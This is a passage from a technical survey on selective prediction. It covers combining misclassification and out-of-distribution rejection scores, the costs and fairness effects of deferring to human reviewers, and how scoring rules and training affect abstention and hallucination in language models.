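The best rule can be written as rejecting inputs whose MSP is above a threshold that depends on the input, so Narasimhan and colleagues call it the "precise opposite" of MSP. This wording is misleading, because the threshold would be 0.95 for the first photograph and 0.10 for the second, and calculating it requires the probability of a fox. A high MSP is therefore not a general sign of an unseen class, although in one of their illustrations, with three known clusters of points and one unseen cluster, the unseen points do get higher MSPs than the known ones.

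Other scores based only on the known classes' probabilities, such as the margin between the top two, have the same weakness. A joint system needs separate information about where OOD inputs are likely to appear.

### Multiplying two scores

Xia and Bouganis get this information from the network's features. Their method, softmax information retaining combination (SIRC), combines a softmax score S₁, such as MSP, with a feature score S₂ that tends to be lower for OOD inputs:

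C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))).

Here S₁max is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for MSP. The system rejects inputs with a low C. Developers calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of S₂ on ID data, then set a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ. For S₂, Xia and Bouganis used either the L1 norm of the features (the sum of their absolute values) or the negative of a residual score.

When an input has an MSP of 0.95 and an average S₂, the second factor is 1.05 and C is −0.05. If S₂ is one standard deviation below average, the factor is still only 1.14, so ordinary variation in the features barely changes the ranking of ID errors. If S₂ is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4 and C is −0.42, the same score as an input with an MSP of 0.60 and an average S₂.

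The weakness of multiplying is that the feature score has no effect when MSP is exactly 1, because C is then 0, its highest possible value. In practice, rounding can bring MSP to exactly 1. The joint rule adds its two terms, so a high density ratio is enough for a rejection. Narasimhan and colleagues conclude that SIRC is not optimal in general.

Xia and Bouganis had decided against adding the scores, because a plain sum of MSP and a feature score loses too much ability to separate ID errors from correct predictions. This is compatible with the joint rule, which adds the density ratio instead. That ratio is close to zero for most ID inputs if OOD inputs rarely look like them. A raw feature score varies among ordinary ID inputs, so adding it would change their ranking.

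### Plug-in estimators

A plug-in estimator replaces the unknown quantities in the best rule with estimates. In Narasimhan and colleagues' first version, which trains only on ID data, MSP stands in for the highest class posterior, and an existing OOD score s(x) stands in for p_in(x)/p_out(x). The system rejects x if

(1 − c_in − c_out) MSP(x) − c_out/s(x) < 1 − 2c_in − c_out,

which is the joint rule rearranged.

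This formula requires a ratio with the right numerical value, but most OOD scores only rank inputs. If all of a network's features were ten times larger, the L1 norm would rank inputs as before, but the density term would have a tenth of its previous weight. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that the plug-in often does worse than SIRC when the estimated ratio is inaccurate.

A second version estimates the ratio from data. It requires labelled ID examples and an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, such as logs from a deployed system. A network learns to classify the ID examples and, with a separate output, to tell them from the mixture. That output estimates p_mix(x)/p_in(x). If a share m of the mixture is ID, then

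p_out(x)/p_in(x) = [p_mix(x)/p_in(x) − m] / (1 − m).

For example, if 90% of the mixture is ID and the network's estimate for an input is 1.1, the density ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2. An estimate of 1.0 would give a ratio of 1, so small errors in the estimate can greatly change the ratio when the mixture contains few OOD inputs.

The method estimates m by averaging p_mix(x)/p_in(x) over inputs that could not be OOD. Narasimhan and colleagues say such inputs are easy to find, but used a random sample of ID images in their experiments. The average over a random sample is too high if OOD inputs can look like ID ones, as when the faulty sensor gives a reading near zero.

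Both versions let developers state a limit on the share of all inputs the system may reject, instead of c_in and c_out. They also choose a weight w for accepting an OOD input, with 1 − w for an ID error. A search over a price λ per rejection then looks for the rule that meets the limit:

reject x if (1 − w) e(x) + (w − λπ) p_out(x)/p_in(x) > λ(1 − π).

The OOD share π appears in this formula, and the experiments assume that developers know it.

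Franc and colleagues instead propose double-score methods, which combine one existing score for misclassification with another for OOD detection. They report that this simple strategy consistently beat the state of the art. The methods differ in what developers must know:

| Method | OOD data | OOD share | Costs or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRC | None to build the score | Not part of the score | Only for setting the threshold |
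| Plug-in, ID training data only | None for training | Assumed known | Weight w and a rejection limit |
| Plug-in with a mixture | Unlabelled ID and OOD inputs | Assumed known | Weight w and a rejection limit |
| Double score, cost version | Enough to scale the density term | Needed | All costs |
| Double score, acceptance limits | Enough to check the OOD limit | Not needed | Two acceptance limits |

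### How much the joint methods gain

Narasimhan and colleagues tested a network trained on ImageNet without OOD data, using equal numbers of ID and OOD test images. They counted an accepted OOD image three times as much as an ID error. The table shows the resulting risk, averaged over all rejection rates, so lower is better.

| Method | Faces | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Other classes (ImageNet-O) |
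|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC with L1 norm | 0.248 | 0.222 | 0.226 | 0.313 |
| Plug-in with L1 norm | 0.337 | 0.261 | 0.270 | 0.333 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.219 | 0.327 |
| Plug-in with residual | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.252 | 0.378 |

The plug-in's performance depends more on the quality of the feature score than SIRC's does. With the residual, the plug-in had the best result on five of eight OOD sets but was worse than plain MSP on the other three. With the L1 norm, it was worse than MSP on all eight, while SIRC stayed within 0.013 of MSP.

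On CIFAR-100, with house numbers as the OOD images, the risk was 0.307 for MSP, 0.258 for SIRC and 0.205 for the plug-in with the residual. For scenes, all three were between 0.324 and 0.338. The version trained on a mixture had a much lower risk on scenes when the OOD part of the mixture also came from the scenes dataset (0.199) than when it came from a collection of random photographs (0.305). Narasimhan and colleagues stress that one of their three estimators usually had the lowest risk, but a user has to choose one in advance, and the best one changed with the OOD images.

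The OOD share matters even more. When house numbers made up a quarter of the test images, the risk was 0.166 for MSP, 0.133 for SIRC with the residual and 0.110 for the plug-in with the residual. When they made up 1%, the risks were 0.063, 0.062 and 0.062. Methods trained on outliers can even do worse than MSP when OOD inputs are this rare, as outlier exposure did with a risk of 0.084. For a system that receives few OOD inputs, MSP would have been almost as good as any other method in this test.

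The mixture-trained plug-in also did well on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, with a risk of 0.185 compared with 0.359 for MSP. However, this test counts every accepted corrupted image as a failure, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues later tested the same methods on near and far OOD images and found much smaller gains. For CIFAR-100 with far OOD images, the AURC × 1,000 was 368 for MSP, 355 for SIRC with the residual and 357 for the plug-in with the residual. On ImageNet, both methods were slightly worse than MSP. The plug-in with the L1 norm performed almost the same as MSP on CIFAR-100, so its density term probably had hardly any weight. The two papers used different networks, OOD images and costs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

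### Two thresholds instead of one score

Li and colleagues argue that a single score cannot detect both likely errors and foreign inputs well, so their system applies a separate threshold to each of two scores. Separate thresholds are simple to adjust, but they cannot reproduce the joint rule. In the worked example, the best system accepts the slightly unclear input and the slightly unusual one, but rejects the input that is both. Any pair of thresholds strict enough to reject that input also rejects at least one of the other two.

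To evaluate such systems, Li and colleagues propose two metrics, DS-F1 and DS-AURC, where DS stands for double scoring. DS-F1 combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly labelled, with recall, the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly. For one pair of thresholds,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair achieves on the test data. Suppose a test set has 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, and the system accepts 700 correctly labelled ID inputs, 50 mislabelled ones and 100 OOD inputs. Precision is 700/850, recall is 700/1,000, and F1 is 75.7%. Even perfect rejection does not give 100% if the classifier makes errors. With an accuracy of 77.3%, the maximum is 87.2%.

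In DS-AURC, coverage is the share of ID inputs the system accepts, and every accepted OOD input counts as an error. Several pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, so the metric takes the lowest risk at each coverage level and averages these risks.

MSP plus a second score cannot do worse than MSP alone on these metrics, because the search can set the second threshold low enough to accept every input. Li and colleagues' finding that two scores consistently beat one therefore follows partly from how the metrics are defined, and the size of the gain is more informative. The table shows this gain for the best of the 18 second scores they tried.

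| Training data and OOD images | MSP alone, AURC × 1,000 | MSP with the best second score, DS-AURC × 1,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near | 202.6 | 196.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100, far | 368.1 | 313.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet, near | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| ImageNet, far | 98.2 | 77.3 | 21% |

The gains were large for far OOD images and marginal for near ones. DS-F1 rose less, by at most 2.1 percentage points for far images and 0.3 for near ones. A second score can help even if it performs poorly alone. On the far CIFAR-100 images, MSP worked best when combined with the Gram score, which compares correlations between features with those in the training data. The Gram score alone had an AURC of 549, far worse than MSP's.

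The difference between near and far OOD images was smaller for DINOv3, a large pre-trained Vision Transformer. Adding ReAct, the score that caps unusually large values inside the network, reduced its DS-AURC by 13% for near images and 18% for far ones. Near OOD images may therefore cause fewer problems for networks with better features.

For near images on CIFAR-100, better training helped more than adding a second score. Li and colleagues' training recipe, SURE+, mixes training images with one another and with textures, and averages the network's parameters over training. It lowered the DS-AURC of MSP alone from 202.4 to 173.5 for near images and from 367.6 to 314.0 for far ones. Part of this gain comes from fewer errors, since accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%. For DINOv3 on ImageNet, the second score helped more. On near images, adding ReAct lowered the DS-AURC from 168.3 to 146.4, while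 SURE+ with MSP alone lowered it only to 156.0.

### Comparing training methods

Li and colleagues motivate their metrics with conflicting results from two ways of training a CIFAR-100 classifier. The first is ordinary training with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probabilities for the correct class. The second is CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. CutMix gave slightly higher accuracy (77.8% compared with 77.3%) and, with one particular OOD score, detected handwritten digits better. But its MSP was worse at ranking ID errors, with an AURC of 68.7 compared with 61.6.

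Ordinary training does better on the joint metrics when MSP is paired with that OOD score, KL matching. On far images, its DS-F1 is 57.1, compared with 55.9 for CutMix. With a nearest-neighbour score instead, CutMix has the higher DS-F1 on far images, 59.8 to 58.3, and also the better DS-AURC, while ordinary training remains ahead on near images. A joint metric scores a complete system, but does not establish which training method is more reliable in general.

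### Thresholds chosen on the test data

DS-F1 uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data, which a developer cannot know before deployment. In one experiment, Li and colleagues checked how much this matters by choosing thresholds with CIFAR-100 validation images and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then testing the system on CIFAR-100 test images and handwritten digits.

| Scores | F1, thresholds from validation data | F1, best thresholds for the test data | Difference |
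|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 | 2.8 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 | 5.4 |
| MSP and ReAct | 26.0 | 31.9 | 5.9 |

The system would score 31.9 under DS-F1, but it achieved 26.0 with thresholds a developer could have chosen. Using two scores still beat using the better single score, but the lead shrank from 1.6 points to 1.1. Li and colleagues conclude that double scoring reduces the performance gap between choosing thresholds and deploying them, but the gap was largest for double scoring.

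Chance probably explains little of it, because two thresholds can hardly overfit more than ten thousand test images. More likely, the best thresholds depend on the kind and number of OOD inputs. For the pair of scores, the best MSP threshold was 0.927 with CIFAR-10 and 0.371 with handwritten digits.

DS-AURC is optimistic because it picks the best of several threshold pairs at the same coverage, which requires knowing which test inputs are OOD and which predictions are wrong. Ordinary AURC avoids this problem because it uses one score, so each coverage corresponds to one threshold. A fairer test would choose the pair for each coverage on validation data, with different OOD inputs from those in the test.

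The published figures also contain an inconsistency. An input must clear both thresholds, so swapping the roles of the two scores should not change DS-F1. Yet for near images on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues report 67.5 with MSP as the ID score and ViM as the OOD score, but 47.3 with the roles reversed. The lower figure is also below the 67.4 for MSP alone, which is impossible under the metric's definition. The threshold search probably missed some of the allowed pairs, so the 47.3 is not good evidence for their conclusion that ViM is a poor ID score in a double-scoring system.

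## What abstention costs and who bears it

Rejecting an input leaves the classifier exactly as it was. The selective risk falls because the classifier no longer answers its hardest cases, but someone else now has to decide them. Let c be the coverage, r the selective risk, and h the error rate of whoever handles the rejected inputs. The error rate of the whole system is

c × r + (1 − c) × h.

For the two normal distributions, Chow's rule with d = 0.1 gives a coverage of 47.9% and a selective risk of 3.7%. Suppose the rejected inputs go to a person who sees only the same measurement. That person can do no better than the classifier, which would have erred on 27% of these inputs, so the system's error rate is 15.9%, the same as without abstention. If the person instead takes a second, independent reading and averages the two, the person's error rate on these inputs, h, falls to 12% and the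 system's falls to 8.2%. Taking two readings of every input would give 7.9%, so abstention gives almost the full benefit with about half the extra measurements.

### A reviewer with limited time

Reviewers make more mistakes when they have to hurry. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 scans a day and would get 100 of them wrong. A doctor has time to check 100 scans carefully and gets 15% of them wrong. If the doctor has to check 200 scans in the same time, the error rate rises to 25%, and with 300 it rises to 35%.

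| Scans rejected | Classifier's errors on the rest | Selective risk | Doctor's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 65 | 7.2% | 15 | 80 |
| 200 | 40 | 5.0% | 50 | 90 |
| 300 | 25 | 3.6% | 105 | 130 |

Rejecting 300 scans gives the lowest selective risk but the most errors overall. Waiting also has a cost. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when experts have limited capacity, the cost of deferring a case depends on the current state of the system. The rejection cost d in Chow's rule is then no longer fixed.

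In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated reviewers who improve over their first few cases and then tire. On CIFAR-100, a tired reviewer's accuracy eventually fell to between 40% and 50%, while the classifier's was 65%. A policy that tracked the reviewer's workload was more accurate at every coverage level than four methods that assume constant human accuracy. However, no real reviewers took part, and the simulated ones were as accurate on unclear images as on clear ones. Real people disagree most about unclear images, so the simulation probably overstates the benefit of passing hard cases to a person.

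### How people respond to a withheld prediction

Knowing that the system abstained may also change people's decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, using written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and 259 clinicians. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of these. The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. They were randomly shown either all the AI's predictions or a version that replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with a message that the model deferred to them. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

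| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference in accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease is absent. Tiredness may also have contributed, because every clinician began by treating patients without AI. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had.

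A developer who estimated h from the clinicians' unaided work would have expected an error rate of 38% on these decisions, but the actual rate was 45%. The experiment also flattered the rejector, which used the true diagnoses to choose what to withhold. Real rejectors withhold many correct answers. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested an automated assessor on 216 synthetic job-interview answers. One check required the assessor to give the same recommendation for three wordings of an answer. It withheld 11 further recommendations, ten of which had matched the reference assessment. (The references were themselves partly the work of AI.)

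### Abstaining or improving the classifier

Developers can quickly add a threshold to an existing classifier, but they then pay for the review of every rejected input for as long as the system runs. If a classifier receives 10,000 inputs a month and rejects 20% of them, and each review costs £2, reviews cost £4,000 a month. A £20,000 labelling project that halved the rejections at the same selective risk would save £2,000 a month and pay for itself in ten months.

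More labels may achieve this, or the system may need a stronger model or a new measurement instead. It depends on why the classifier errs, which the reviewers' answers help to identify. If reviewers find the rejected inputs easy and agree on the labels, the classifier is probably missing something it could learn, and their labels are useful training examples. If they disagree, more labels of the same kind will probably not help. Developers should also have people check a random sample of the released predictions, because confident errors never reach the reviewers otherwise.

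### When abstention lowers a group's accuracy

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. For each dataset, they formed groups by combining the true label with an attribute that tends to occur with one label but doesn't determine it. The last column of the table describes the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

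| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond or not, from photographs of celebrities | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung, from X-rays | A support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
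| MultiNLI | How one sentence relates to another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

In CelebA, the worst group tends to be blond men, who make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. A classifier that treats being male as evidence against blond hair will label many of these men "not blond" with high confidence. A confidence threshold keeps these errors and removes low-confidence answers, many of which are correct. On MultiNLI, abstention did help the worst group, raising its accuracy from 65% at full coverage to 75% at half coverage, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%.

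Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the margin, here meaning the confidence score with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. (It is not the logit margin.) With a threshold of τ, the system releases correct predictions with margins of at least τ and wrong ones with margins of −τ or below. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the margin, accuracy on the released predictions is

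A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Their theorem covers margin distributions that are symmetric and "left-log-concave", meaning the logarithm of F is concave below the mean. The normal distribution meets both conditions. For a group with such a distribution, a stricter threshold improves accuracy if the group's accuracy without abstention is at least 50%, and reduces it otherwise. When accuracy is below 50%, most of the distribution lies on the wrong side of zero and the correct predictions are in the thinner tail, so a stricter threshold removes a larger share of them than of the wrong predictions.

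Suppose 95% of inputs come from a large group whose margins are normally distributed with mean 1, and 5% come from a small group whose margins are normally distributed with mean −0.5. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

| Group | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Coverage with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52% |
| Small | 30.9% | 17.8% | 38% |
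| All inputs | 81.5% | 92.8% | 52% |

The small group's share of all released errors has grown from 19% to 42%, but a developer who looked only at the bottom row would see a clear success.

The theorem fits CelebA, where the worst group's accuracy starts below 50%. It does not cover Waterbirds or CheXpert-device, where the worst group's accuracy starts above 50% but its margin distribution is skewed. Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which classifiers were known to rely on misleading attributes, and they strengthened the link between fluid and support devices in the X-ray data, so their results show that abstention can harm a group but not how often it does so in practice.

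Improving accuracy on the weak group before adding a threshold works better. Jones and colleagues retrained the networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. On all five datasets, the worst group's accuracy then rose as the networks abstained more often. The method requires group labels for the training data, which developers often lack. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) gives a related condition for models that predict a number. If the model's features contain everything that group membership could reveal about the target, rejecting the inputs with the highest variance lowers the average squared error in every group.

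### When a group gets fewer answers

Abstention can also disadvantage a group when the system abstains on its members more often. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, argue that confidence thresholds cause the most abstentions in the smallest subgroups, because small samples give less certain estimates. They estimate the probability of an outcome seen in K of N similar people as (K + 1)/(N + 2). If nobody had the outcome, the estimate is 20% for a subgroup of three and about 1% for a subgroup of a hundred. A system that requires 90% confidence would answer "no" for the large subgroup and abstain for the small one, although the observed rate is zero in both.

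In Adult, a standard dataset of personal records, 37% of non-white people belong to subgroups of at most 25 people with identical recorded characteristics, compared with 9% of white people. These figures don't measure rejection rates, and they suggest more abstention for non-white people only if the confidence score falls when data is scarce. The CelebA classifier had seen few blond men, yet it was often confident and wrong about them. Small groups may therefore get too few answers if a classifier is cautious, or too many wrong ones if it is overconfident.

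Recent tests suggest that the gap in coverage between groups depends on the confidence score and the data. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that all groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the score is statistically independent of group membership. On Waterbirds, the margin score gave a larger coverage gap than the maximum logit with all three image encoders tested, but on another dataset neither score was consistently better. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict students' answers and abstain on about 20% of them. The abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender group, but it rose from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones, probably because older students get harder questions.

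Separate thresholds for each group can equalise coverage or error rates, but often not both. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 2% and 8%, and the confidence score cannot separate correct predictions from wrong ones within either group. If the target is an average error rate of 5%, a shared threshold can accept everyone, but the second group still has an 8% error rate. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) describes this as low-error groups subsidising high-error ones. If each group must meet the target separately, the system answers everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Only a better classifier or a better score for the second group avoids this choice.

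Withholding predictions more often for some groups can also create legal problems. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) describe loan applicants who wait longer and depend on one loan officer's unaided judgment because the system withholds their predictions, while others get a quick decision with AI support. They argue that this can amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010 if it falls mainly on a protected group. They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but accept that this may not improve decisions. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did worse when they saw wrong predictions, which is some reason for caution, although those predictions carried no warning.

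### What to do after a rejection

The right response to a rejection depends on its cause. When the system rejects a reading of 0 from the two normal distributions, a second reading will often settle the label. When it rejects a reading of 8, a second reading from the same faulty sensor won't help, and someone should inspect the sensor. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) gives similar causes for photographs of emergency vehicles. Ambiguity may come from a poor image or a partly hidden vehicle, so another photograph could help. Novelty may mean the developers need to add a class and retrain the classifier.

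Collecting more data can also be the wrong response when conditions have changed. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) found that the number of ratings was a useful confidence signal when recommending films to users with few ratings. But when the test data came from a later period, stricter thresholds based on that number lowered accuracy as often as random abstention did. Old ratings may describe tastes that a user no longer has, so the system needs recent data.

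These differences are a good argument for recording the reasons separately, even when both lead to a rejection. A joint system already calculates an error term and a density term, so storing both takes almost no extra work. Storing the two numbers is better than choosing one label because some rejections have no single reason. The slightly unclear and slightly unusual input in the earlier example crossed the threshold only because the two terms added up. Separate records also help when developers adjust the threshold to keep the total rejection rate fixed, for example at 20% of inputs every day. The total then can't show that a camera has failed, but the density terms may.

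The argument is weaker for individual cases, because the recorded reason is only an estimate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 daily inputs are OOD, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 5% of ID inputs. It raises 575 flags, of which only 80 (14%) are correct, so an engineer who investigated every flag would waste most of their time. But if the OOD share rises to 5%, the daily number of flags rises to 875. That increase is far larger than chance would explain, so it is worth investigating.

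Reviewers may also benefit from knowing the reason for an abstention. According to O'Neill and Costello, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) argues that people need to understand why a model declined to predict. But a message about abstention may have changed the clinicians' decisions, and a wrong reason could mislead a reviewer further. Developers can safely log both terms from the start, but they should test any explanation on reviewers before displaying it.

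## Language models and the missing border of the training distribution

To record the two reasons for a rejection separately, a developer needs some idea of where the training distribution ends. The developer of a pet classifier has some idea, because the training photographs all show cats and dogs. The boundary is harder to locate for a large language model, which learns from much of the web and whose users can type anything. Nearly every question resembles something in the training text, but few long prompts appear there word for word.

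The strict definition of an in-distribution (ID) input is little help here because web pages and users' prompts have different distributions. Every prompt would count as out-of-distribution (OOD), even a request for the capital of France. For part of their theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) assume instead that the training data contain dialogues whose prompts follow the same distribution as users' prompts, but they call this assumption unrealistic.

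Researchers therefore draw the border somewhere else. Some use the fine-tuning set, the smaller labelled dataset with which developers adapt a pretrained model to one task. Others treat each benchmark as its own domain. *To Adapt or to Annotate* (2022), for example, classifies the differences between question-answering datasets by whether the questions change, the answers to given questions change, or both. Still others sort questions by whether anyone could answer them, regardless of where the questions came from.

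### Three kinds of failure

These borders pick out different failures.

| Failure | Example | Remedy besides abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | The model gives the wrong birthday for a minor politician | A better model, or a search |
| Definite answer to an unanswerable or underspecified question | The model names a dose for a dog whose weight the owner left out | Asking for the weight |
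| Mistake on an unfamiliar kind of input | A model fine-tuned on encyclopaedia passages misreads a news article | Training on news articles |

The first failure corresponds to an ID error and the third to an error on an OOD input. These two overlap because an unfamiliar question usually has an answer too. The second resembles the ImageNet photographs that show no object from the 1,000 classes. Every available label for those photographs is wrong, so a better model could not label them correctly, just as it could not work out the dog's dose.

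### Selective question answering

The border of the training distribution was still fairly clear when Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied abstention in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are stretches of text from Wikipedia passages. The OOD inputs were questions from five other datasets, some based on news articles or web snippets. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of these datasets.

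The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in the other datasets. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) reflected only part of this difference. At an MSP of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so a single threshold accepted too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second, small classifier to predict whether an answer was right. It used the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training examples came from SQuAD and one of the five other datasets, but never the one used in the test. The table averages all 20 combinations of training and test dataset.

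| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Second classifier, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second classifier, trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Ideal ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

A perfect OOD detector would do worse than the second classifier. It would accept only the SQuAD questions, which gives 50% coverage at 81% accuracy, and it could not reach 90% accuracy. It would also reject the 39% of OOD questions that the model gets right.

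The second classifier still benefited from information about each question's source. When it wasn't given the passage length, which varies greatly between datasets, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) did almost as well as the second classifier when all the test questions came from one source. Its weaker performance on mixed sources was mostly due to the mixing itself, because the same MSP corresponded to different accuracy in different sources.

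These tests measured wrong answers to answerable questions, half of which were unfamiliar. A separate test used SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer. Treating low confidence as a sign of an unanswerable question scored 54.0% with the second classifier and 53.1% with MSP, while always giving the most common response would have scored 48.9%. The unanswerable questions look much like the answerable ones, and a model trained only on answerable questions has had no examples that would teach it to be less confident on the others.

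### Errors without any shift

Kalai and colleagues show that a language model can make many errors even when users' questions come from exactly the training distribution and the training text contains no mistakes. Their main example is birthdays, which follow no pattern a model could learn.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about someone whose birthday appears only once. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share, called the singleton rate, to estimate the chance that the next question is about someone whose birthday never appeared. The model can only guess those birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so its error rate on birthdays should be about 20%.

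The formal result for birthdays is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the singleton rate and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the responses it rates as likely and the probability of those responses in the training distribution. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the bound is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived an earlier version that did not cover prompts or the answer "I don't know".

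The term δ means that a model can avoid errors by being badly calibrated. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a badly calibrated model of its training text, which is full of definite answers. Kalai and colleagues conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond imitating text. Later training can teach a model to abstain.

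"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists distribution shift as a separate cause of errors. For example, a question about whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may be rare in the training text and mislead some models. But an error on an unusual question can have another cause. The language model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. A related model that spells the word out first counts correctly, so the error probably has more to do with DeepSeek-V3's limitations than with the question being unusual.

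### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors persist because of how models are usually tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and 64 on average if it guesses.

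They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t. This is Chow's rule with d = 1 − t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the guessing model scores 64 − 108 = −44 while the abstaining one still scores 60. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.)

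In the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, already scores wrong guesses lower than abstentions. Both target wrong answers to answerable questions.

The argument about incentives is persuasive, but it doesn't show how much a different reward would change a model. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* by giving a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below c, so c plays the same role as t.

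Simply maximising the average reward often failed. In a maze task where the program could either reach the goal or retreat to a safe square, every c of 0.3 or more produced a policy that always retreated. Once a policy almost always gives the same response, standard training methods barely change it. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first logarithm falls without limit as the probability of a right answer approaches zero, which keeps pushing the model to attempt problems but also means it continues to guess sometimes. If c is 0.8 and every attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, this objective is highest when the model attempts the problem 22% of the time, although the average reward would be highest if it never attempted it.

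On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the share of wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the ordinary model never abstained, the cautious one answered about 27% of the problems, and two-thirds of those answers were right. The mathematics experiments used small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and only problems that had answers.

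### Confidence from agreement between answers

Other methods leave the model unchanged and add a confidence score. Zollo and colleagues recalibrate such a score using agreement between two answers instead of correctness labels. Their method needs the second answer only during fitting. In use, the model answers each question once, and the fitted function converts that answer's score into an expected rate of agreement.

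Two answers provide little information about a single question, so the method pools many questions. If 200 first answers score near 0.7 and the second answer agrees with the first in 120 cases, the confidence for that score is about 60%. On average, this equals the agreement rate that a hundred answers to each question would give.

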